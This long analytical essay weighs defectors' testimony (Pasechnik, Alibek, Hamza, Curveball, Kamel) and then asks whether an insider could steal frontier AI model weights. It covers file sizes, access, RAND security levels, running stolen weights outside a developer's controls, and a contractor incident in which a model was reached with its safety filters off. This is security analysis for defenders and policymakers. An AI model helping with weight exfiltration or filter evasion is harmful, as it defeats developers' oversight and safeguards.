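In February 1996 the brothers drove back to Iraq with their families. Armed men met them just inside the border and put the women and children into separate cars. Within days, Saddam's daughters had divorced their husbands. On 23 February gunmen attacked the house where the brothers were staying and killed them both, along with their father, their sister and her children. The Iraqi media described it as a fight with relatives who felt the defection had dishonoured their tribe. Saddam endorsed the killings afterwards, but claimed he would have stopped them if he had known, because he had pardoned the brothers.

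His hosts had kept him safe for six months but had given him nothing to do. Britain found Pasechnik a laboratory job, and the Americans paid Alibek as a consultant, so both men could make a living from what they knew. Kamel had no such trade to practise abroad, and nobody intended to give him the position he wanted. A quiet life under protection in another country might not have satisfied him either. Still, the governments that had questioned him had a practical reason to try harder to keep him. He said he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's weapons, and in 2002, when those governments needed to know whether Iraq had really destroyed them, they could no longer ask him.

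## How far a defector's word can be trusted

A government deciding how much of a defector's story to believe can ask whether the person is who they claim to be, whether they saw what they describe, whether they gain by saying it, and whether anyone can check it without them. People often treat these four questions as one, although a good answer to one provides little evidence about the others. British intelligence confirmed Pasechnik's identity within hours, but that could not show whether he was right about Biopreparat's budget.

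A defector's motive to exaggerate is a reason to look harder for evidence that confirms or contradicts the testimony, but it doesn't make the testimony false. Nearly every defector wants asylum, so a government that rejected all testimony with a motive behind it would have almost none left.

### What Alibek saw and what he inferred

Ken Alibek's identity was never much in doubt, because American officials had met him when he toured their old weapons sites in 1991. He had commanded the Stepnogorsk plant, so he had witnessed the things he was most specific about. Philip Russell, a retired army general who worked on smallpox defences for the Bush administration, told the Los Angeles Times he was convinced that Alibek had solid first-hand information about anthrax production.

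Russell trusted Alibek less on engineered viruses. Alibek had said that Soviet scientists tried to modify smallpox so it could kill even vaccinated people, and had spoken of combining it with genes from another virus. Russell came to think he was "more fanciful than precise in some of his recollections". When Russell pressed him on such claims, Alibek turned out to have heard them from somebody else. Alibek replied that those comments came from articles he had read in Russia's scientific literature.

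With that reply, he concedes that he had not seen the work himself. But he also offers a better way to check the claim, because other specialists can read an article. Still, an article would show only what scientists had published, which might be some way from a finished weapon.

His claims about Iraq and North Korea were weaker still. He told American intelligence that several Soviet specialists had gone to the two countries, and that both might have obtained anthrax and smallpox. Charles Bailey, a former head of the Fort Detrick laboratory who followed the debriefings and later worked with Alibek, recalled that Alibek thought any country with anthrax also had smallpox. This was a poor inference, because anthrax still occurs naturally in livestock, while smallpox survives only in laboratories.

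The claim about emigrating specialists has little support either. Leitenberg reports in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* that only about ten scientists are known to have left the former Soviet Union for any country suspected of wanting biological weapons. Iran recruited some of them, but most came from academic institutes outside the weapons program. Others may have left in secret, but there would have to be many of them for Alibek's warnings to be accurate.

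American officials took the smallpox threat seriously anyway. On 18 September 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told the House Armed Services Committee that an Iraqi smallpox attack could kill as many as a million Americans. Alibek had helped to spread this fear, though there were other reasons for it, and in March 2003 he said he had "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. No one found smallpox in Iraq. In 2007 Alibek still defended the claim, telling the Los Angeles Times that people who had visited Iraqi sites were sure there had been an offensive program. This was also hearsay. Russell said that after so many years of searching, "I don't think anybody could have hid it."

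North Korea has never allowed such a search, so that claim has been neither verified nor refuted. According to Leitenberg, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said in January 2007 only that the country's biotechnology could support producing biological agents.

Alibek also contradicted himself about Russia. In 2000 he said that the defence ministry still had four active research and production sites. A Russian news agency reported that he said in Almaty in November 2005 that Russia had stopped all work on biological weapons by the early 1990s. The Los Angeles Times asked Bailey whether the contradiction made him reassess Alibek's earlier warnings about other countries. "Definitely, it does," he said. Alibek had left Russia in 1992, so he could not have witnessed what its defence ministry was doing in 2000. The contradiction should affect his account of Stepnogorsk much less,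 because he had been there.

### Khidir Hamza's title

Khidir Hamza, an American-trained physicist, had worked in Iraq's nuclear program since the 1970s, but he overstated his rank. Daniel Pipes, introducing an interview with him, wrote that by 1987 Hamza was director general of the nuclear weapons program and therefore Iraq's leading nuclear physicist. Hamza escaped through northern Iraq in August 1994, and the United States refused to admit him for a year.

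UN inspectors heard a very different description of Hamza when they interviewed Hussein Kamel in August 1995. Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA produced the first page of a document that the inspectors had received by fax that April, supposedly a letter to Kamel from a member of a special committee. According to UNSCOM's note, Kamel said it was false and full of mistakes, and Zifferero replied that the inspectors had come to the same conclusion. When Zifferero then mentioned that Hamza was connected with the document, Kamel called Hamza a professional liar who was useless at the work and always wanted promotion.

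Kamel's insult is weak evidence, because he had his own reputation to protect and nothing in the note shows that Hamza forged the letter. The rest of the conversation is a better check on Hamza's title. Kamel and Zifferero named the men in charge of the main nuclear projects: Jaffar, Ubeidi, and Khalid Sa'id, who ran a group at the Al Atheer weapons site. Neither ranked Hamza with these men. The note stayed confidential until 2003, so the public could not compare it with Hamza's claims until then.

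For a while Hamza was a careful witness. In 1999 he was working at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, when a magazine reported that Iraq had acquired a reactor for its weapons program and was secretly building an enrichment plant. Hamza called the report "Certifiable nonsense", although its author had interviewed him. That November two of his colleagues, Albright and O'Neill, wrote in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (1999) that he had held several high-level posts in the program before the Gulf War.

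A year later Hamza published a memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*. At a Carnegie Endowment event about the book in 2000, he said that Iraq's nuclear effort had continued with some success after the Gulf War. David Albright, until then an ally, said that the book was "full of technical inaccuracies" and that Hamza "exaggerated his own importance", according to Times Higher Education. Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, said that Hamza had done theoretical work but had an "aversion to scientific experimentation" and avoided any job that would have made him a bombmaker, Global Policy Forum reported. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, called Hamza a fraud and said his name did not appear in the program's records. Albright's view is the most persuasive because he had worked with Hamza and had once vouched for him.

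American politicians and journalists mostly accepted the title. Fox News' *Iraqi Defector Warns Congress of Saddam's Weapons* introduced him as a former director of the nuclear weapons program. He told lawmakers that Iraq would have three nuclear missiles by 2005 unless the United States overthrew Saddam at once, and called this a conservative estimate. He also testified to the House Armed Services Committee the day after Rumsfeld. The committee was more careful and listed him as a "Former Iraqi Nuclear Engineer" in its hearing record, *Iraq's Weapons Mass Destruction Program and Technology Exports* (2002).

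But even if Hamza had run the whole program, he could not have known what Iraq was building in 2002, eight years after he left. His forecast was an opinion and needed support from someone with more recent access. After the invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear weapons program. By October 2003 Hamza was helping the occupation authorities deal with Iraq's nuclear scientists, according to a hostile article on DefenceTalk.

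### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, did more damage than Hamza, and for three years American intelligence barely checked who he was. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of public evidence that includes the 2005 report of the Silberman-Robb presidential commission, says CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. Alwan arrived in Munich in November 1999. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories that inspectors could not find. He claimed to be a project manager who had helped design them, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005).

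The BND questioned him and passed the results to the DIA, which sent almost 100 reports to American intelligence agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. He spoke in English and Arabic, the BND translated his words into German, and the DIA translated them into English.

Nobody along this chain took responsibility for checking the man. The DIA's human intelligence branch regarded itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether he was believable. CIA analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was. American contractors had reproduced his design and found it worked. UN inspectors had once found Iraqi documents about mobile production, and satellite pictures showed some buildings where he said they were.

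None of this showed that the laboratories existed. The design could have been workable without anyone having built it, and the defector could have described a building because he had once visited it. Margaret Henoch, a CIA officer who handled dealings with the Germans, argued much the same at a tense meeting in December 2002. She added that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help to settle in Germany than after he got it. The analyst who defended him knew the reports better, and her view prevailed.

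The agencies could check his account independently with satellite pictures, and in 2001 it failed that check. Pictures of one site showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible. They suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites, but the same reasoning could have dismissed any picture that contradicted him.

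There had been other warnings. The only American to meet Curveball before the war saw him in May 2000 and noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's head of European operations, said that a German official privately warned him that autumn that Curveball might be making things up. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the official remembered saying only that nobody could verify the information. Even this milder warning should have prompted the government to check on Curveball before relying on him.

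In a joint estimate in October 2002, US intelligence agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and described Curveball as a credible defector. By "credible" they apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they had vetted him.

Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the Security Council on 5 February 2003 and said that other sources had corroborated them. Drumheller said he had warned Tenet by telephone the night before, but Tenet remembered the call as a request for a phone number. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, wrote that he had not known the source was a likely fabricator and would never have let Powell use the material if he had. Prados finds Tenet's and McLaughlin's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

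After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators learned from the former supervisors of Curveball, a defector who had described mobile biological weapons labs, that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret program began. He had also said that an accident killed twelve workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. When CIA officers questioned him in person in March 2004, he could not explain a wall that blocked the route he said the labs had used. The agency withdrew his reports two months later and concluded that he had probably invented the story to get permanent asylum.

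### What a second source adds

The corroboration that Powell mentioned would have been valuable if the sources had been independent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has a secret weapons program, and then a defector reports that the program exists. Suppose also that a source of this quality would report a program in 60% of the cases where there is one and in 20% of the cases where there isn't. In 100 such cases, 30 rivals would have a program and 70 would not, so there would be 18 true reports and 14 false ones. The defector's report therefore raises the chance that the program exists from 30% to 18 out of 32, or about 56%.

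A second, independent source of equal quality would confirm 60% of the 18 true reports and 20% of the 14 false ones. That leaves 10.8 true reports and 2.8 false ones, so the chance that a confirmed report is true rises to about 79%. Each independent report triples the odds, from 3:7 to 9:7 and then to 27:7. A source who only repeats the first one confirms all 32 reports, so the chance stays at 56%.

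Real sources are often partly independent. If the second source repeats the first one half the time and reports independently otherwise, the chance rises to only about 63%.

American analysts thought three other sources supported Curveball, each with a single report. Four independent sources of the quality assumed here would raise a 30% chance that the story was true to about 97%. But one of the three, another asylum seeker, took back his story in October 2003. The DIA had labelled a second source a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, so analysts began using it again two months later, and it ended up in Powell's speech. The third also proved unreliable. A source who would tell the same story whether or not it was true leaves the estimate at 30%, however many reports he files.

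Pasechnik and Alibek were much closer to being independent sources, at least on whether the Soviet program existed. Each described weapons work he had managed himself, Pasechnik in Leningrad and Alibek at Stepnogorsk. They left three years apart and went to different governments.

Pasechnik and Alibek were less independent as witnesses to the program as a whole. Both worked for Biopreparat, so they probably got any totals for staff or spending from the same headquarters, and both could have repeated one official's exaggeration. Alibek had also handled Biopreparat's reply to the 1990 démarche, which gave him some idea of what the West had learned, partly from Pasechnik. His American questioners knew Pasechnik's account too, and their questions could have suggested answers to him. Any agreement between the two men on Biopreparat's size should therefore count for less than their agreement that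 it made weapons.

Russia admitted the violation a month before Alibek reached America, though it had strong reason to deny it, so his word was hardly needed to establish that the program had existed. His testimony was worth more on subjects the admission left vague, such as how much the plants could produce. The Americans also had the fewest other witnesses on those subjects.

### Disbelieving a true report

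Governments can also lose by rejecting true testimony. Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons was largely right. The Iraq Survey Group recovered only chemical munitions from before the Gulf War, and concluded that Saddam had ordered Kamel to have the biological weapons destroyed in 1991.

Kamel was a better witness than Hamza or Curveball on almost every count. Everyone knew who he was, and by his own account he had given the order to destroy the chemical weapons. The doubt Tim Dowse described to the Iraq Inquiry was about Kamel's knowledge of the chemical weapons, not the biological ones. Saddam's government would have said the weapons were gone whether or not it was true, so its denials meant little. Kamel wanted foreign help against Saddam, which gave him a reason to say the weapons still existed, so his claim that they were gone should have counted for much more.

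The claim was hard to check. According to passages of the CIA's 2006 review that Time published, Iraq's leaders seem to have panicked when the inspections proved more intrusive than expected, and got rid of the evidence along with the weapons. Inspectors could not confirm that the weapons were gone, and many people took this as a sign that Iraq still had them. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections before the war, told the Arms Control Association that he had warned against equating "not accounted for" with "existing".

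Rolf Ekeus called Kamel a liar when the interview became public, but softened his view within weeks. In April 2003 he told the Los Angeles Times that many weapons had survived longer than Kamel claimed, but that Kamel may have believed what he said. He also said he would not be surprised if American troops never found any. If Kamel was mistaken rather than lying, that was a reason to ask how he knew what he claimed instead of ignoring him.

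The CIA's review found that Iraq's clumsy but genuine attempts to be more open had seemed to confirm that it could hide things. The CIA had reasoned similarly about Curveball's mobile laboratories in a memo for a senior policymaker, taking UN inspectors' years of fruitless searching as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

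## Whether a defector could carry model weights

A government that receives model weights can check them by running the model, whereas Curveball's listeners had to decide whether to believe him. The file would be easy to carry, but getting access to it and taking it out of a secured building would be hard. Even then, the recipient would have limited time to benefit before other models caught up.

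The worry about defectors and weights depends on five premises:

1. The file is small enough for one person to carry.
2. Somebody who is willing to leave has access to it.
3. That person can get it out of a secured site.
4. The recipient can run it.
5. It stays valuable while newer models and free rivals appear.

All five have to be true. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only about one in three. The real chances vary, since size is hardly an obstacle, while access and removal depend on how carefully a developer guards its servers.

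### How big the file is

A weights file contains numbers called parameters. Its size is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. A trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits each.

Anyone can check this formula against a model with published weights, such as Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, most of which take up 4 bits each, so the formula gives about half a terabyte. The download is larger, about 0.6 terabytes, because some parameters take up 16 bits each.

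Leading American developers keep their parameter counts secret, so the size of their files is a guess. But a wrong guess makes little practical difference:

| Parameters | File size at 8 bits | File size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
| 5 trillion | 5 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
| 10 trillion | 10 terabytes | 20 terabytes |

A pocket-sized portable drive can hold 8 terabytes, and the largest ordinary hard drives hold more than 30, so one person could carry even the biggest model in the table in one hand.

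Moving the papers from the Iraqi chicken farm took a convoy, even though much of the collection was on microfiche, which weighs less than the same pages on paper. A million sheets of paper weigh about five tonnes. Scanned in black and white at very roughly 100 kilobytes a page, they would take up about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits.

OpenAI has already delivered model weights by hand. In 2025 it installed o3, then its latest reasoning model, on the supercomputer Venado, according to an announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes the delivery in a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases.

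Venado was not yet on a secure network when the briefcases arrived. Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced in January that it would move the machine to a classified network, where scientists from three national laboratories would share it, and it did so by August. The delivery confirms that a leading model's weights are portable, but it doesn't show how easily someone could steal them, because OpenAI had approved the trip and the courier had guards.

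### Who has access to it

Someone can use a model every day without having access to its weights. The user sends a question to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. Many of the developer's employees may use the model this way too.

An incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. After an outside tip in April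 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes.

Nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the model only until Anthropic cut off their access, but with a copy of the weights they could have kept using it indefinitely.

Some employees need to handle the weights, such as those who train the models or maintain the machines that run them. A developer can keep this group small by storing the weights on a few secured servers, but it can't eliminate the group or be sure who in it will later want to defect. Pasechnik's superiors sent him to France as a reward for good work, and he defected during the trip.

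Access to weights also depends less on rank than access to Biopreparat's secrets did. A systems engineer at an AI company might be able to copy an entire model without knowing how the researchers improved it. Dividing knowledge among many people limits what any one defector can reveal, but it doesn't protect the weights, which hold the results of everyone's work in one file.

An engineer who took weights from an American company might not count as a defector, because Americans can usually leave the country when they like. The engineer would be closer to A.Q. Khan, who left the Netherlands freely with centrifuge designs. China limits the travel of some AI researchers, so someone who left a Chinese company with its weights would fit the definition better. But several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so a defector would gain nothing by taking those.

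### Getting it out of the building

The usual scale for measuring how well a developer guards its weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the scale to the methods developers use to build their models.

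The second report describes what a developer would have to do at each level. The first two levels are basic security and normal industry practice. At level 3, the developer formally classifies its data, divides up its networks, checks its suppliers and runs a program to detect insiders who might steal. At levels 4 and 5, which resemble a weapons laboratory, staff work in isolated, shielded facilities after government-standard vetting, and the developer restricts their travel and communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a company could do all of this without government help.

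These measures are meant to protect methods, which are spread around an organisation. Protecting weights is less disruptive, since a developer can concentrate on the machines that hold them. A company might therefore aim for level 4 protection of its weights and stay at level 2 for its methods.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 for weights (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed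 Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact level. But according to Faisal, the company had already conceded in an August risk report that sophisticated insiders were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer meets that standard. This is better evidence about defectors than the RAND rating, because it deals with insiders directly and Anthropic had little reason to make its own security sound worse.

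Anthropic also has its own scale. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was introducing a standard called ASL-3, partly to stop people from illicitly obtaining its weights. The 3 in the name doesn't mean that the company has reached level 3 on RAND's scale. An online summary of Anthropic's later safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites a RAND report as finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community.

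A defector's chance of getting past these safeguards may depend on whether a state is helping. A level 3 program is supposed to catch an employee who acts alone on impulse. A foreign intelligence service could give the same person training and time to prepare. Pasechnik seems to have planned his escape alone, while Alibekov had official help.

The best-documented theft by an AI company insider so far involved documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets from the company's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic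 espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

The secrets that the department lists concerned the design of Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None were model weights. Ding had been talking to one Chinese technology company about becoming its chief technology officer, and he was founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Like Khan, he had both stolen records and enough skill to use them.

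Ding's case is evidence that an employee can remove secret material for most of a year and keep his job. It is weaker evidence that an employee could take model weights. At 100 kilobytes a page, the 2,000 pages he took would be about 200 megabytes, and a 1-terabyte model is about 5,000 times larger. A copy of that size is easier to notice, provided the company is watching for one. Google might also have guarded its weights more closely than its engineering documents.

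A hostile government may not need a defector to get model weights. The warnings in the Financial Times were mainly about hackers, who could copy the weights from abroad without anyone having to defect. Hackers who kept their access could also take the next model, as could a spy who stayed in the job, like Klaus Fuchs, while a defector can deliver only once. But a defector could also explain the weights, and perhaps get them out of a network that outsiders cannot reach.

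### Running it somewhere else

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, anyone who holds a frontier model's weights has an "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can run the model, or train it further for their own purposes, without paying for the research that produced it. Vox reported that demand for the newly installed model at Los Alamos was overwhelming from the start.

That claim assumes that the recipient has suitable computers. A model generally runs at a practical speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each with about 96 gigabytes of this memory. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 11 such chips, and somewhat more in practice because the chips also need working memory. A government, a large company or a well-funded university could obtain one or two dozen.

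Running a stolen model at scale would be harder than getting it started. With a few dozen chips, a recipient could study the model and use it on a handful of important projects. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as a research workforce, would take a large data centre. Ding evidently saw a market for that kind of computing power. In an application to a Chinese government talent program, he wrote that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A country short of chips could use stolen weights to avoid training a model itself, but it would still need chips to run the model.

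Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, so the country that lost them could still restrict the supply of advanced chips, the obvious chokepoint. Such restrictions would do little against a recipient that needs only a dozen chips and already has them.

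The recipient also needs software that can load the weights and use them in the right order. Developers of open-weight models publish this software with the weights, but closed developers keep theirs private, so a thief who took only the weights would have to reconstruct it. The weights file would help, because it contains clues to the model's structure, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Competent engineers who had worked with similar models could probably reconstruct the software. It is hard to say how long they would need, since there is no public case of anyone doing this with a stolen frontier model.

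The Los Alamos installation doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI was a willing partner and could supply whatever software and advice the laboratory needed. A defector could give a foreign government some of the same help. Someone who had run the model at work would know which settings mattered and which faults to expect, the kind of practical knowledge that weapons scientists also found hard to write down. The code is also tiny compared with the weights, so a person who could take the weights could probably take the code too.

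Even with those difficulties, model weights compare well with biological weapons knowledge from a recipient's point of view. The Soviet collaboration on Volgograd's animal pathogens lasted seven years, whereas a team that got a model file running properly would know that day whether it worked.

The developer's controls would not come with the weights. Anthropic could shut its contractors out of Mythos Preview because the model was running on machines Anthropic controlled. If the model were running on someone else's machines, Anthropic could not cut off a user, filter questions or read the logs. The recipient could also train the model to stop refusing requests.

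### How long it stays valuable

A stolen model saves the recipient the time it would have needed to get an equally good model without stealing. If the best free model is six months behind the stolen one, the theft saves about six months. If the recipient's own researchers would have built an equally good model in four months, the theft saves only those four months.

The lead shrinks quickly because methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match the stolen model after two years with an eighth of the computing that went into the original. Meanwhile, the effective computing power behind leading developers' new models has been growing about 15-fold a year, because methods have been improving about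 threefold and training runs have been growing about fivefold.

The weights in the Los Alamos briefcases, for example, belonged to OpenAI's o3, which was among the most capable models in the world in May 2025. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so a thief who had copied the o3 weights would now have a working but outdated model.

Rivals can also get part of a model's abilities without a defector, through distillation. They collect large numbers of the model's answers and train a different model on them. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation makes a defector less necessary, but it usually produces an imperfect imitation, and the developer can try to detect and block the accounts that collect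 the answers. Someone with the weights could collect as many answers as their chips allowed, without the developer monitoring them.

Whether a stolen model is worth the risk to the person who carries it and the government that accepts it depends on the intended use. An old model is worth little to a company that wants to sell the best chatbot. But some harmful uses only require a model that is good enough. If a model can help a novice do something dangerous in biology, it will still be able to in two years, even if much better models exist by then. Bomb designs from 1945 have similarly kept their value, because a crude bomb can still destroy a city.

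A short lead can also be enough if the recipient uses it to get further ahead. The recipient could use the stolen model for its own AI research or to write training material for its next model. It could also search the model for weaknesses, which would be valuable if the other country's government relied on the same model for secret work. These uses all favour a recipient that already has strong AI researchers and is ready to start as soon as the file arrives.

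### What an employee can carry in memory

Nobody can memorise model weights. A terabyte of data would fill more than 300 million pages if printed as ordinary text. But a researcher can memorise some of the algorithmic insights that went into a model, meaning the methods and design knowledge its developers used.

Some of these insights improve a model's main training, some improve the model after that training, and others make the finished model faster or more capable in use. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which an employee would have to copy. But some of the most important ideas are short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts at their workshop said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

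An insight can also outlast any single model. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of the method before its inventors published it could have made every model it trained from then on more useful, though the method alone would not have given it a model to run. For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any one set of weights.

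That judgement holds only for a recipient that can train models. An insight is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, just as a weapons scientist's skills are most useful to a country that already has a working team. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example of clever methods making up for a lack of computing power, but it still needed a lot of chips. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out the earlier research and experiments, and analysts have estimated that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware.

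A defector who brought a drive full of weights to a small country with a few dozen chips would transform what it could do with AI, while a new training method would be almost useless to it. A leading AI power might prefer the method, because it already has good models and could apply the method to all its future ones. It would gain the most from a senior researcher who remembered which experiments had failed, since that would save it from repeating them.

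Insights are also harder to guard. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a developer can't lock them up on a few servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could get hold of them. The 20 experts they consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting employees or getting them to talk, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. These ratings are opinions from a single workshop and some follow-up interviews, and nobody has counted how often such leaks happen. The ratings are plausible, though, because people who change jobs take what they know with them, and a search can't detect it.

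The main defence the report recommends is compartmentalisation, which means letting each employee see only the part of the work they need, as Biopreparat did. An AI developer that did the same would lose less when a researcher left, but its researchers would also learn less from each other and probably make fewer valuable discoveries.

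## What a receiving government would face if a defector brought weights

A government that received model weights from a defector would have to decide how much to trust the file, what to do with it and how to keep it from spreading. Among closed states, China is the most likely source of such a defector, because it builds strong models and has begun to control the foreign travel of the people who make them.

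### China's controls on AI staff

The Chinese government has published rules that punish people for taking technology abroad, but reports that AI staff need permission to travel come from unnamed sources.

In early 2025, DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports, according to insiders cited in The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The company had about 130 staff, and it was unclear how many were affected or whether the company or the state had ordered the passport rule. That March, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI researchers and founders against visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would leak secrets, or that American authorities would detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

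By May 2026, some people in China's AI industry, including founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. Some AI engineers had already had to report their travel plans, but had not always needed approval. Bloomberg's sources said that officials chose people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to questions. Much of the other coverage repeats Bloomberg's report and so adds no independent support. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that staff at several companies were surrendering their passports, but Bloomberg's article mentions only approvals.

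In September Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to some families. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips. The requirement is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. Bloomberg's sources expected Beijing to add more people over time.

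The published rules are narrower. Outbound investment regulations in force since 1 July 2026 restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders" in connection with prohibited exports, according to a translation quoted in *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The regulations also cover cross-border technical guidance and training. The law firm Freshfields explains that they extend existing export bans to indirect transfers, so a company can't send an engineer abroad to transfer something it is banned from exporting.

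A second regulation took effect on 15 September. Ministries can now bar a citizen from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Officials must normally give the person written reasons, but can withhold them if national security is at stake. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the rules, note that these bans have no fixed length and require a violation, so someone's job or employer is not enough. The regulation creates no general system of exit approvals, so if the system Bloomberg described exists, it must rest on some other authority.

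China's internet regulator said the new rules were aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). That would do little to reassure an engineer at a leading AI company. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders won't know how widely Beijing applies the rules until there are cases.

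The Soviet Union was much stricter. All its citizens needed permission to go abroad, and Pasechnik ran an institute for years before he got it. Chinese citizens travel in large numbers, and the reported approvals apply only to selected people, so an engineer can leave before officials select them. Bloomberg notes that the policy may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, when they would know less. People who have already left may hesitate to return. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that moves back to China might now be "one way journeys".

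The family restrictions are closer to Soviet practice. They would have seriously hindered Alibekov, who refused to leave without his wife and children, but not Pasechnik, whose family joined him later. Controls can also turn emigrants into defectors, because someone who could once have openly taken a job in California now has to escape. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma of the research centre Carnegie China as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

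### Which models would be worth carrying

Chinese developers publish many of their weights, so a defector would have reason to carry only models that a company has not yet released or has decided to keep private, and models adapted for the armed forces or intelligence services.

An unreleased model could lose most of its value on the day the company published it. A military model might keep its value for longer, because a rival would want it mainly as evidence, like Kamel's records, rather than as a weapon. Even a rival with better models could learn from it which tasks Chinese officers wanted help with and how well the model did them.

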